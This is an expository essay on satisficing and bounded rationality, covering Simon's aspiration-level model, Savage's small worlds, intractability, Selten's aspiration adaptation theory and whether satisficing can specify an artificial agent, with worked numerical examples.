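# Satisficing and other ways of deciding with limited computation

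## Limited computation and the standard of rational choice

An agent satisfices when it goes through its options and takes the first that meets its aspiration level, the standard an option must reach to count as good enough. An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1955 to explain how people choose when they cannot work out the best option. He was objecting to a standard of rational choice that requires more knowledge and calculation than people can manage.

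### Expected utility

The standard is expected-utility maximisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of means to one's ends. The agent lists the acts open to it, the states the world might be in, and the consequence of each act in each state. It gives every consequence a number, its utility, for how much it wants that consequence, and it gives every state a probability. The expected utility of an act *a* is the average of its utilities over all the states *s*, weighted by their probabilities:

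EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

The agent should pick an act for which this number is highest.

The statistician Savage (1972, first published 1954) illustrated the set-up with an omelet in *Foundations of Statistics*. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth egg may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage described the consequences in words, but to put numbers on them, suppose that each egg in the omelet adds 10 points, washing a saucer subtracts 3, each good egg wasted subtracts 2, and the cook thinks the sixth egg is good with probability 0.9. Breaking a rotten egg into the bowl wastes all five good ones, for a score of −10.

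| Act | Egg good (0.9) | Egg rotten (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 60 | −10 | 53 |
| Break into saucer | 57 | 47 | 56 |
| Throw away | 48 | 50 | 48.2 |

The saucer wins. If the cook were more than 95% sure of the egg, the bowl would win.

The best-known argument for maximizing expected utility goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets it out. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, and it regards no outcome as infinitely better than another. Suppose also that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses its preference between them. Then there are utilities for which the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. This theorem describes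 the pattern of an agent's preferences, not how the agent arrives at them. An agent that starts with utilities and probabilities still has to calculate expected utilities to find the best act.

The cook's sum is trivial with three acts and two states, but the cook had to know a great deal before doing it. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes these "severe demands". The agent must know the full set of options, though real people usually consider only some of them. It must know exactly what every possible outcome would be, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences, and how probable each outcome is. It must be able to rank all the outcomes on one scale, even when comparing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige. And it needs the computing power to combine all this.

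Savage noticed that to comply fully with that last demand of the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In the theory, a mathematical truth has probability 1 even for someone who has not worked it out. Savage wondered whether the cost of thinking could be added to the theory, and suspected, but could not prove, that this would lead to paradox.

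### Where the computation runs out

Savage considered a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. The simple remedy was to replace the two states in the cook's decision table with four, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to the culinary question. This is sound, but every further yes-or-no question doubles the number of states, and twenty such questions produce more than a million. Savage recognized that, taken to its limit, this approach would require a person to choose, now and once for all, a detailed policy for the rest of life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that even planning a picnic or playing chess on the full principle is beyond human power. Savage's solution was to apply the theory to "small worlds", simplified problems that leave most things out, while admitting to having no general criteria for selecting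 them. This is a large concession, because the theory can be applied only after someone has simplified the problem, and it does not guide the choice of how to do so.

Chess shows how much computation a perfect choice can require, even when the rules are exact and nothing is hidden. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black can be played in roughly 1,000 ways. A typical game has 40 such pairs, which gives 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Shannon estimated that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move (the division in fact gives something nearer 10¹⁰⁶). A perfect move still exists, because every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw, and one could in principle find out which by working backwards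 from the ends of all the games. Shannon imagined that two players with unlimited intellect would look at the pieces, and one would resign or offer a draw before the first move.

A large number of possible solutions does not by itself make a problem intractable, though popular accounts often assume it does. In the problem of finding the shortest round trip through *n* stops, there are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible tours, which is 181,440 for ten stops and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for twenty. The *Washington Post* once claimed that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the most efficient route between 22 cities. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports an exact solution to a far larger problem. William Cook and colleagues found a tour of all the bars and proved that no reordering would save even one second of the estimated walking time, although the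 number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. Instead of checking the tours one by one, their method first solves an easier problem, in which half a traveller may take each branch of a fork, and then adds restrictions until only whole routes remain.

Route planning is hard because nobody knows a method that finds the shortest route for *every* set of stops in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of stops. The number of possible routes is not itself the reason. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when it is well-defined but no known method can find its best answer in a practical time. Whether a fast method for route planning could exist is a form of the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That question was still open in late November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each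 released a proof of an algebraic counterpart. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this counterpart as a long-standing "warmup" for P versus NP. Exact answers can take a lot of computation. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that an earlier tour of 49,603 historic sites in the United States took 231 years of processor time.

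Finding a good answer often takes much less computation than finding a provably best one. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave language models a plain description of problems in stock control, queueing and product selection, with a fixed limit on computation. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched or beat the best existing method on almost all the test cases, even when it had to commit to an algorithm before seeing them. Beating the best existing method does not guarantee an optimal answer, but it shows that good answers can be found to problems that are intractable to solve exactly.

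The difficulty can also arise when there are few options. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) studied agents with a short, fixed list of acts and states who receive a piece of evidence before they choose. A drug regulator, for example, may understand how a drug's safety, the design of a trial and the laboratory's procedures together produce a test result, but still have to compute from that description how probable the result is if the drug is safe and if it is not. Liu proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that unless one act is best in every state, no fast procedure picks the best act for every such process and every piece of evidence. The omelet problem has no such act, because the bowl is best if the egg is good and the bin is best if it is rotten. A cook reading a coded stamp on the egg could therefore face an intractable problem with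 only three acts, two states and two possible stamps.

Even if an agent is willing to settle for a fixed fraction of the best payoff, Liu found that a fast procedure can guarantee only what the agent could get by ignoring the evidence and always doing the same thing, if the guarantee must hold after every piece of evidence. Simulating the process gives good approximate answers when there are not too many possible pieces of evidence and the agent can accept a small chance of failure. These are worst-case results, and particular cases can be far easier, as the Korean bars show.

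### Risk, ambiguity, uncertainty and intractability

Limited computing power is only one of the things that can keep an agent from choosing the best act. In *Satisficing*, a survey of six decades of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) distinguish it from several kinds of missing knowledge.

Under *risk*, the agent knows all the outcomes and their probabilities, as in a bet that wins €20 or loses €10 on the toss of a fair coin. Under *ambiguity*, the agent knows all the outcomes but not all their probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's well-known gambles, for example, a player bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn without knowing the full mix of colours inside. Under *uncertainty*, the agent doesn't even know all the outcomes. The standard example is Savage's picnic, where things can happen that the planner could not have named beforehand. Many economists use "ambiguity"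 and "uncertainty" as synonyms, which hides the difference between not knowing how likely an outcome is and not having thought of it at all.

*Intractability* is independent of these distinctions. Chess involves no chance and no hidden information, but nobody can compute the best opening move. A problem of risk can be easy, like the coin toss, or intractable, like many scheduling problems with known probabilities of delay. The distinction matters in practice because a faster computer helps with an intractable problem but can't, by itself, add missing outcomes to a list. Real problems often combine both difficulties. A delivery firm, for example, has to compute a route when streets may close for reasons nobody has listed.

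Artinger and colleagues read Savage as placing both intractable and uncertain problems entirely outside expected utility theory, and conclude that such problems need a different theory of decision. Savage's claim is milder, since he grants that nobody can fully apply the principle to planning a picnic but recommends applying it to a small world cut out of the larger one. Much of the disagreement between defenders of expected utility and defenders of simpler rules is about how much is lost by reducing the problem in this way.

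### Bounded rationality

In 1955 Simon proposed replacing the ideal of the all-knowing "economic man" with "a kind of rational behavior" that real organisms can achieve, given the information they can get, the computing capacity they have and the environments they live in. This programme is called bounded rationality, the study of sensible choice by agents with limited information, time and computing power. It treats the agent's own limits as part of the problem, so that, in Simon's phrase, part of the "environment" may lie within the skin of the organism. Simon argued that limits on calculation belong in the theory of choice because, like an animal's top speed, they restrict what the agent can do.

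Economists could reply with Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic so long as its predictions are accurate enough. On this view, people might behave *as if* they maximised expected utility without calculating anything. This defence is fair where real choices are close to the optimal ones. It doesn't help with chess, because nobody can compute what a perfect player would do, so there is no prediction to compare with anyone's behaviour. Simon also wanted a model of both the process of choosing and its result, and he saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people facing complex choices perform the calculations of the classical theory.

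People have since used the phrase "bounded rationality" for quite different projects. Many economists treat it as ordinary maximisation that also counts the time, effort and money that information and thought require. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky kept expected utility as the standard and catalogued the ways people fall short of it. Simon resisted this second reading in particular, writing in 1985 that "bounded rationality is not irrationality".

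### Description, norm and specification

Part of this disagreement arises because people are asking different questions. Some want a description of how agents choose, and others want a norm for how agents should choose. Someone building an agent needs a specification, which is a statement of what the agent must do, precise enough to determine whether any given program meets it.

Savage called his first postulate (that preferences form a consistent ranking) and the postulates that follow it a "crude and shallow" theory of how people behave. He wanted them mainly as a norm, "to police my own decisions for consistency", much as people use logic to catch contradictions in their beliefs without supposing that anyone's beliefs are free of them. Evidence that people break the rules of expected utility therefore counts against the description but not against the norm, at least until someone argues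 that the norm is too demanding.

Philosophers have argued that if "ought" implies "can", nobody ought to be fully consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* uses Christopher Cherniak's example of the apparently modest rule that one should not hold inconsistent beliefs. A person with 140 independent beliefs would have about 1.4 × 10⁴² possibilities to check, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls these pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs; the larger figure is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.) Defenders of the ideal answer that physicists also begin with models that leave out friction, and that a person who checks more beliefs still does better than one who checks fewer. Critics reply that physicists add friction back later, while many philosophers treat their conclusions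 about ideal agents as final.

The defenders' answer works better for ranking people who apply the same method more or less thoroughly than for choosing between methods. A chess player who can't tell how close any move comes to the perfect one gets no help from being told to come as close as possible. Some later writers responded by building the limits into the norm, which then requires the best program that a given machine can run. They call this property bounded optimality.

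A specification can fail in ways that a norm or a description does not. Shannon remarked that designing a machine to play perfect chess was impractical and that designing one to play merely legal chess was trivial. He wanted a machine that played "a skilful game". Perfect play and legal play are both specifications, since a program either meets them or does not. Liu's requirement that a procedure choose the best act on every input is also a specification, but a proof shows that no fast program can meet it. A designer would want skilful play, but "skilful" is not yet a specification, because someone would have to name an opponent and a score before a program could be tested against it.

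In his 1955 paper on "good enough" choices, Simon mainly wanted to develop a theory of how people and organisations decide. He also wrote in the conclusion that a survey of definitions of rationality "might suggest directions for the design and use of computing equipment".

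## How satisficing works, step by step

Simon's 1955 model keeps the basic parts of expected utility theory (options, outcomes and pay-offs) but requires much less of the agent. The agent looks at fewer options, sorts outcomes into good enough and not good enough, and can do without probabilities.

### The 1955 model

Simon first distinguishes the options open to the agent from the options the agent considers. Hundreds of flats may be for rent in a city, but a person may choose among only the twelve listed in the local paper. Each option can lead to one or more outcomes, and the agent needs to know only which outcomes are possible.

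The largest simplification is to give each outcome a pay-off of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not, instead of its own utility. Simon's example is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price and anything less unsatisfactory. The $15,000 is the aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology. Artinger and colleagues trace the term to Dembo's work in German in 1931 and Lewin's in English in 1935.

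The agent then picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes and looks for an option whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. If it examines the options one at a time, it takes the first that passes.

Suppose the cook with the doubtful sixth egg uses this rule and wants at least 45 points. Breaking the egg into the bowl could score 60 or −10, so it fails. Breaking it into a saucer could score 57 or 47, and throwing it away could score 48 or 50, so both pass. The cook takes whichever of the two comes to mind first. The rule doesn't use the 90% probability that the egg is good, which would give the saucer an expected utility almost eight points higher than throwing the egg away.

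An option that passes is certain to be satisfactory if the agent has listed its possible outcomes correctly. But several options may pass, or none. If the cook wants 50 points, all three acts fail. The rule is also strict, since one bad outcome excludes an option, however unlikely that outcome is. In a 1953 draft of the paper, Simon listed milder versions that use probabilities. The agent could accept an option whose expected pay-off reaches the level, or one with a small enough chance of falling short. If the cook wants 50 points and tolerates a one-in-ten chance of getting less, the bowl and the saucer pass under either version.

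Simon anticipated the complaint that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. Part of his answer was that the seller may never have both offers at once, because buyers come one after another and each wants a reply before the next arrives. He also argued that extra money may matter so little above a certain point that a two-valued scale is a fair approximation. Neither point applies to a seller who has both offers and cares about the difference, so that seller should take the higher one.

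### Good plans and best plans

Simon compared the procedure with linear programming, a branch of mathematics used for planning under fixed limits. A plan is *feasible* if it stays within the limits, and *optimal* if no other feasible plan has a higher pay-off. Simon suggested treating the pay-off as one more limit. The planner sets a minimum pay-off and looks for any plan that reaches it while staying within the original limits.

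Suppose a factory has 100 workers and 90 tonnes of steel. Each engine takes 4 workers and 2 tonnes and earns 30. Each boiler takes 2 workers and 3 tonnes and earns 20. The manager wants a profit of at least 700, and someone proposes 15 engines and 15 boilers. That plan needs 90 workers and 75 tonnes and earns 750, so the manager can accept it after calculating just these three totals. The best plan is 15 engines and 20 boilers, which earns 850, but the manager doesn't need to find it or know how far 750 is from the best.

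How much work this saves depends on the minimum. A manager who set it at 850 would have to find the optimal plan. Anyone who could always tell whether some plan reaches a given profit could find the highest possible profit by raising the minimum step by step until no plan reaches it. Simon therefore said the procedure is a sufficient substitute for optimising, provided the minimum can be set "reasonably".

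Simon thought that chess players choose many of their moves this way. At move 20, White has a rough idea of some clearly won positions that could arise by move 30. White picks a move that seems to lead to one of them and then goes through Black's replies. If every reply still leads to a clearly won position, White plays the move; otherwise, White tries another. White never has to score positions on a fine scale and can ignore most of the possible moves.

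Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, can unfold in about 10²⁴ legal ways, consistent with Shannon's estimate of 30 legal moves per position. Simon had to examine fewer than 100 of them. This was a rough experiment by one person, and the positions suited the method. The 1953 draft describes them as "chess combinations", which are sequences where one player's threats leave the other few sensible replies. Simon noted that the saving depends on the player being able to recognise a good share of the won positions as won. In a quiet position with no clear win in sight, White would have nothing to aim for.

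White can also be wrong that a move passes. Simon noted in the draft that an attacker's calculations are incomplete, and described the defender's task as finding the lines the attacker has misjudged.

### Several goals at once

Simon's model also does without the single scale of expected utility theory. Each goal can keep its own scale and its own aspiration level. If *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on are the pay-offs on the separate goals, and *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on are the levels, an outcome is satisfactory when

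*V*ᵢ ≥ *k*ᵢ for every goal *i*.

Suppose an applicant wants a salary of at least €40,000 and at least 20 days of holiday. A job with €42,000 and 22 days is acceptable, but one with €90,000 and 19 days is not. The applicant never has to decide how much money a day of holiday is worth, which makes the choice much easier for someone who has no idea. However, no salary can make up for the missing day. As Artinger and colleagues point out, the applicant can still change one level without changing the other, and lowering the holiday level to 19 days would make the second job acceptable.

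Simon applied the same condition to two other cases. In a group decision, each member has a level, and a proposal passes if it meets everyone's level. When an option has several possible outcomes, the agent can treat each outcome as a separate goal and set the same level for all of them. The level is then a guaranteed minimum, as it was for the cook.

### Changing the level or widening the search

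If no option passes, the agent has to change something, such as its aspiration level. Simon proposed a "vague principle" for a series of choices, in which the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Lowering the level eventually makes some option acceptable, while raising it reduces the number of acceptable options to nearly one. Over time, the agent therefore tends to have at least one acceptable option but not many, although the basic rule guarantees neither.

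The agent can instead keep its level where it is and consider more options. Simon called an organism that mainly does this after failure more persistent than one that mainly lowers its level. He had also seen people look for more options when he gave students and friends a problem with a risky option whose odds nobody could work out. Many refused to choose from the list and tried to invent safer options. An agent may combine the two responses. Simon also thought that levels probably do not rise and fall with equal ease.

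This leaves several things open, including the starting level, the size of each change and the number of failures that counts as "hard". Wall (2021) had to settle them to write the computer simulation in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*. Wall's agent adjusts its level as Simon suggested, and it also has a maximum number of options it will examine, which grows after a hard search and shrinks after an easy one. Without this maximum, an agent facing only bad options would keep searching and never lower its level.

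Wall simulated managers who each controlled part of an organisation's decisions, and compared satisficing managers with managers who used hill climbing, a common search method that makes a small change only if it improves results. As the managers' decisions came to depend more on one another, the satisficing managers searched intensely, and their aspiration levels rose and fell. Some levels fell below zero, so a manager would accept a change that made results worse. This can help a manager leave a mediocre position where every small change makes results worse and hill climbing gets stuck, but it can also destabilise the organisation. Simon's adjustments make it likely that an agent will find something acceptable, but several agents who keep adjusting to one another's choices may not settle on stable choices.

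### A seller's falling price

A seller with one item starts by asking 100. The seller accepts any offer that reaches the asking price and lowers the price by 3 after every two refused offers. Six buyers will offer 91, 88, 94, 97, 90 and 99, in that order, but the seller does not know this and has to answer each buyer before meeting the next.

| Offer | Aspiration level | What the seller does |
|---|---|---|
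| 91 | 100 | Refuses |
| 88 | 100 | Refuses, and lowers the level to 97 |
| 94 | 97 | Refuses |
| 97 | 97 | Accepts |

The seller never meets the last two buyers. Waiting would have brought 99, but whether the extra 2 would have been worth two more meetings depends on the cost of waiting, which the seller's rule leaves out. Simon ended his 1955 paper with a seller like this, who starts with a high acceptance price, watches the offers and adjusts the price "without ever making probability calculations". An appendix also derives the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the probabilities.

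The result depends on details that Simon's model leaves open. A seller who never moved from 100 would refuse all six offers. A seller who came down by 3 after each refusal would reach 94 by the third buyer and accept 94. A seller who started at 90 would take the first offer, 91.

The order of the offers matters too. If the same six buyers came in reverse order, the seller would refuse 99 and 90, lower the level to 97, and accept the third offer, 97, even though it is less than the 99 already refused. Artinger and colleagues report that Simon later thought "best so far" a better summary of satisficing than "good enough". The accepted offer is always the best so far if the level never falls, because every refused offer was below a level that the accepted offer meets. If the level falls, as it did here, the accepted offer may not be the best so far.

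### The forager of 1956

Simon described an early form of the idea in his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior* and gave the first formal model in the 1955 paper. He introduced the word a year later in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, where he wrote that organisms "adapt well enough to 'satisfice'; they do not, in general, 'optimize'". "Satisfice" is a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, date the companion phrase "bounded rationality" to Simon's 1957 book *Models of Man*.

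The 1955 paper is mostly about the agent's limits, and the 1956 paper is about the agent's environment. It describes an imaginary organism that needs only to eat. According to *How the threat of losses makes people explore more* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2016), the organism can store only a limited amount of energy and must keep its energy above a minimum to survive. It rests when it has enough and otherwise explores until it finds food. On an open plain, it sees only a circle around itself and wanders at random until a heap of food comes into view.

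In another version, the organism lives in a maze of branching paths. Suppose that every junction has four ways out, that no two paths meet again, and that one junction in 10,000 has food. An organism that can see five junctions ahead brings 4⁵ = 1,024 new junctions into view with every move, so each move has about a 10% chance of revealing a meal. If it can survive 50 moves between sighting one meal and sighting the next, its chance of failing to see food in time is about 0.6%. An organism that sees only three junctions ahead brings 64 new ones into view with every move, and its chance of failing is about 73%. Both organisms follow the same crude rule, walking until they see food and then going to it, so the difference in their chances comes from how far they can see.

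*Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a later computer simulation loosely based on the paper, leads to a similar conclusion. Where food is rare, the forager does better if it sees well and moves in a fairly straight line instead of going back over the same ground. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, notes that Simon himself pointed out the forager's likeness to Grey Walter's robots, small wheeled machines that steered by light and touch.

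An organism with several needs, such as food and water, can choose in the same way. It looks for a path that meets each need at a specified level, so it doesn't have to decide how much water a meal is worth.

Simon later turned the maze into a short story, "The Apple", which the blog post *a short story by herbert simon* (2020) reproduces. Its hero, Hugo, lives alone in a castle of innumerable rooms with one-way glass doors that let him see five or six rooms ahead. A few of the rooms contain a meal. At first any meal will do, and Hugo spends about three hours a day looking for food and ten wandering and daydreaming. One day he finds rye bread on the table, thinks of white bread and walks on. His standards rise from then on, until the search takes up nearly all his waking hours and he cannot convince himself that he is any happier. Once, he passes four tables that do not please him, walks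 for three more hours and sits down, famished, at a fifth that is no better. For several days afterwards he is less picky.

Hugo's level rises when food is easy to find and falls after a failure, in line with Simon's vague principle. The danger is that nothing in the principle stops the level from rising so high that the better meals are no longer worth the extra walking.

Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016), in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, argue that Simon limits how far his organism can see but assumes that it sees everything within that range as it really is, as a camera would. In their view, real animals notice what their own nature and purposes lead them to look for. They add that only an observer who already knows all the options could say what the organism has missed. The first objection is partly met in Simon's model, since the organism ignores food when it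 is not hungry. But the model assumes that a hungry organism recognises food on sight, and it does not explain how an agent comes to see something as an option. The objection therefore applies mainly to the set of options the agent considers and does not affect the rule for stopping.

### Selten's aspiration adaptation theory

Simon did not say which aspiration level an agent with several goals should change first. The German economist Reinhard Selten worked out an answer with Heinz Sauermann in 1962. Their answer was available only in German until Selten set it out more formally in English in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996).

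The theory is for an agent whose goals cannot be traded off against each other. In his lecture *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (2011), Selten gave the example of a firm that cares about profit and market share. Each goal has a scale with a fixed set of steps, and the firm's aspiration level is a pair of values, one from each scale. The firm does not know in advance which pairs it can achieve, but it can check any particular pair, for instance by asking its departments. It also has an order of urgency, which determines the goal it would most like to improve next and can change as the levels change.

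Say the firm measures profit in steps of €1 million and market share in steps of 5 percentage points, and starts from a profit of €3 million and a share of 20%, which its departments confirm they can achieve. The process then runs as follows:

1. Profit is more urgent, so the firm asks about €4 million and 20%. The departments can do it.
2. Share is now more urgent, so the firm asks about €4 million and 25%. They can do that too.
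3. Profit is more urgent again, but €5 million and 25% is out of reach.
4. The firm turns to the less urgent goal and asks about €4 million and 30%. This is also out of reach.
5. The firm can't raise either level, so it stops and carries out the plan for €4 million and 25%.

The firm raises only one level at a time, by one step. It might also have been able to reach a profit of €5 million with a market share of 20%, and it would have ended there if profit had stayed more urgent for longer. An optimiser would compare the two results, but Selten's firm never does, because it has no exchange rate between profit and market share.

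The next year, the firm starts from the old level, €4 million in profit and a 25% market share. Suppose costs have risen and the departments can no longer achieve it. The firm then lowers one goal, called the retreat variable, one step at a time. If that goal is profit, the firm asks the departments whether they can achieve €3 million and 25%. They cannot, so it asks about €2 million and 25%, which they can achieve. The firm then tries to raise its goals again. It already knows that it cannot have more profit at this share, so it asks about €2 million and 30%. The departments can achieve that but nothing higher, so the firm stops. It now has less profit and more market share than before, although it never decided that this was a good exchange.

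Selten counts satisficing among the principles of his theory, but his firm does more than Simon's seller, who takes the first acceptable offer. Selten's firm keeps raising its targets for two goals until it cannot raise either one further. If the firm can achieve any pair of targets less demanding than one it can already achieve, then no achievable pair on its scales is better than the final pair on one goal and at least as good on the other. The final pair is therefore efficient, but the firm has no reason to prefer it to the other efficient pairs.

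The theory can also handle dangers with unknown probabilities, by making safety another goal. Selten's example is a financial institution that will probably face a crisis but has no idea how many borrowers will then default. It cannot calculate an expected loss, but it can choose the highest default rates it wants to be able to survive and treat them as an aspiration level. It still has to judge which crises to prepare for, but that is easier than giving each one a probability. Selten thought that people had to use some procedure of this kind, because checking many preferences or probability judgements for consistency is itself intractable. That does not show that his procedure is the right one, and he turned to experiments to find out whether people follow it.

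### Looser uses of the word

In Simon's and Selten's models, an agent that satisfices has an aspiration level and a search procedure. Many later writers keep only the idea of settling for less than the best. For example, *A new theorem of alternatives leading to sufficient conditions* (2026), a mathematics paper, cites Simon in support of a method that looks for a point within a set of limits and tries to reduce another quantity without having to minimize it. The method sets no threshold for that quantity, so it has no aspiration level in Simon's sense.

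Some economists say that an agent satisfices if its choice comes within a fixed distance of the best one. Checking this requires some knowledge of the best choice, whereas Simon's seller needs only a price to compare with each offer. Survey researchers use the word for people who save effort by ticking "don't know", agreeing with every statement or answering at random, although someone who answers at random may have no standard for a good answer.

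"Satisficing" also has several meanings in reinforcement learning research, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) divides this work into methods that aim at satisficing in the paper's own sense and methods that define it differently.

"Satisficing" has several meanings, partly because of Simon. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he said that a decision maker can satisfice either by finding a satisfactory solution for a realistic world or by finding the optimal solution for a simplified one. A cook who maximises expected utility in one of Savage's small worlds is satisficing in the second sense.

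## The view that satisficing describes people but does not specify an agent

If so many procedures count as satisficing, an engineer building a satisficing agent still has to work out most of the design. Researchers in artificial intelligence have often concluded that Simon's theory is good psychology but gives designers little guidance. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian grant that work on satisficing has "descriptive value" for modelling real people and organisations, but find "no general prescriptive framework" in it. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Peter Norvig object that the theory does not settle what counts as good enough.

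Russell and Subramanian want a theory of rational agents to specify a desirable property that designers can prove a program has. Expected-utility maximisation at least has an exact definition. Russell and Norvig call the standard of rationality "mathematically well defined and completely general", in a passage that *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes. They add that designers can often derive from this standard a program that provably meets it, which is largely impossible when the goal is to imitate human thought.

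It is easy to prove that a program satisfices, meaning that it takes the first option that meets its aspiration level, but that alone is no reason to want the program. A program that sells to anyone who offers more than zero also satisfices.

Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the best aspiration level can be calculated for some problems, but they object that the rest of the agent's design stays fixed. For a seller who meets buyers one at a time, such a calculation could find the best price to hold out for, but it would not show whether the seller should invite all the buyers to bid on the same day.

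### What the designer still has to supply

The designer needs a starting aspiration level. Simon's house seller starts "quite high", but how high depends on what buyers are likely to offer, which the seller doesn't know.

The designer also needs a rule for changing the level. Simon said there were a number of ways to define his vague principle formally, but he did not choose one. Later work has not settled how agents set their first level or how they update it. Wall cites papers from 1990 to 2008 in which both questions are still open.

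Simon writes that "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined." This hardly matters for the house seller, who doesn't control the order in which buyers arrive, or for a chess player with two ways to force mate, because either wins. But for a program that has to find the winning move, the order can largely determine how much searching it does. Suppose that 2 of White's 30 legal moves lead to a clearly won position. Two satisficing programs will both end up playing one of these moves, but one that tries checks and captures first may find it on its third attempt, while one that goes through the board square by square may need 29.

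When several acceptable options turn up together, under Simon's usual rule the agent takes the first one it examines. But in the appendix to the 1955 paper, a seller who receives several acceptable offers on one day takes the highest. This is sensible, but it is a different rule, and someone has to decide when it applies. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes a learning program that also compares options, picking the action that looks best so far once any action's average reward exceeds the aspiration level.

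If no action reaches the level, the same program picks one at random. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) describes the economist Ariel Rubinstein's version of satisficing, which takes the last option on the list instead. A homeowner following Rubinstein's rule would sell to the last bidder, however low the bid, whereas Simon's seller would lower the price or look for more buyers.

Simon considered whether an agent that keeps looking is more rational than one that lowers its standards. If pay-offs and search costs could be measured on one scale, he wrote, there would be an optimal degree of persistence. But his central argument was that the agent does not, in general, know these costs. He therefore deliberately left the question open, which is reasonable in a theory of people with limited knowledge but does not help someone who has to program an agent.

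### Four sellers who all satisfice

These choices matter even in the small example of the seller whose six buyers offer 91, 88, 94, 97, 90 and 99, in that order. A seller who starts at 100 and comes down by only 1 after every two refusals is asking 98 when the last buyer arrives, and sells for 99. To compare sellers, suppose that each meeting after the first adds costs for time and travel. The last three columns show the price minus these costs, for three different costs per extra meeting.

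| Starting level and rule | Accepts | Cost 0.5 | Cost 1.5 | Cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| 100, down 3 after each refusal | 94 | 93 | 91 | 88 |
| 100, down 3 after every two refusals | 97 | 95.5 | 92.5 | 88 |
| 100, down 1 after every two refusals | 99 | 96.5 | 91.5 | 84 |

The most patient seller does best if an extra meeting costs less than 1, the seller who comes down by 3 after every two refusals does best if it costs between 1 and 2, and the seller who starts at 90 does best if it costs more than 2. The results also depend on luck, because the most patient seller would have sold nothing if the sixth buyer had not come. All four sellers satisfice, so we can't judge whether a seller is well designed just from knowing that it satisfices. We also need to know what a meeting costs and which other buyers might have come.

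Simon conceded in 1955 that we usually have to construct "a broader criterion of rationality" to find out whether one decision procedure is more rational than another, with both procedures treated as approximations to that criterion. The aspiration level is part of the procedures being compared, so it can't also be the criterion for comparing them.

It is also difficult to test whether an agent satisfices, because its choices can match those of a maximiser. Suppose a tenant always considers four flats in the order A, B, C, D, and only B and D are good enough. When neither is available, the tenant follows Rubinstein's rule and takes the last available one. The tenant therefore takes B if it is available, otherwise D, otherwise C, otherwise A. Somebody who ranked the flats B, D, C, A and always took the best one available would make the same choices. *Decisions over Sequences* notes that satisficing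 over sets of options is indistinguishable from maximising a preference, wherever the threshold lies.

An inspector who saw only the tenant's choices could therefore never show that the tenant was satisficing. The inspector could tell satisficing from maximising by changing the order of the options, because a satisficer who sees D before B takes D, while a maximiser still takes B. So a requirement to satisfice can exclude behaviour only once somebody has fixed the order of search, and Simon had no theory of that order.

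### Substantive and procedural rationality

Simon did not accept that he was only describing people. His 1955 paper suggested that definitions of rationality like his "might have normative as well as descriptive value", particularly for problems far beyond the reach of any computer then in prospect. Much later, in *Bounded Rationality in Social Science*, he translated Voltaire's remark that the best is the enemy of the good as "optimizing is the enemy of satisficing", meaning that an agent too preoccupied with the optimum may not even get an acceptable result. This is advice, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly lists satisficing among the proposals for changing the normative standard.

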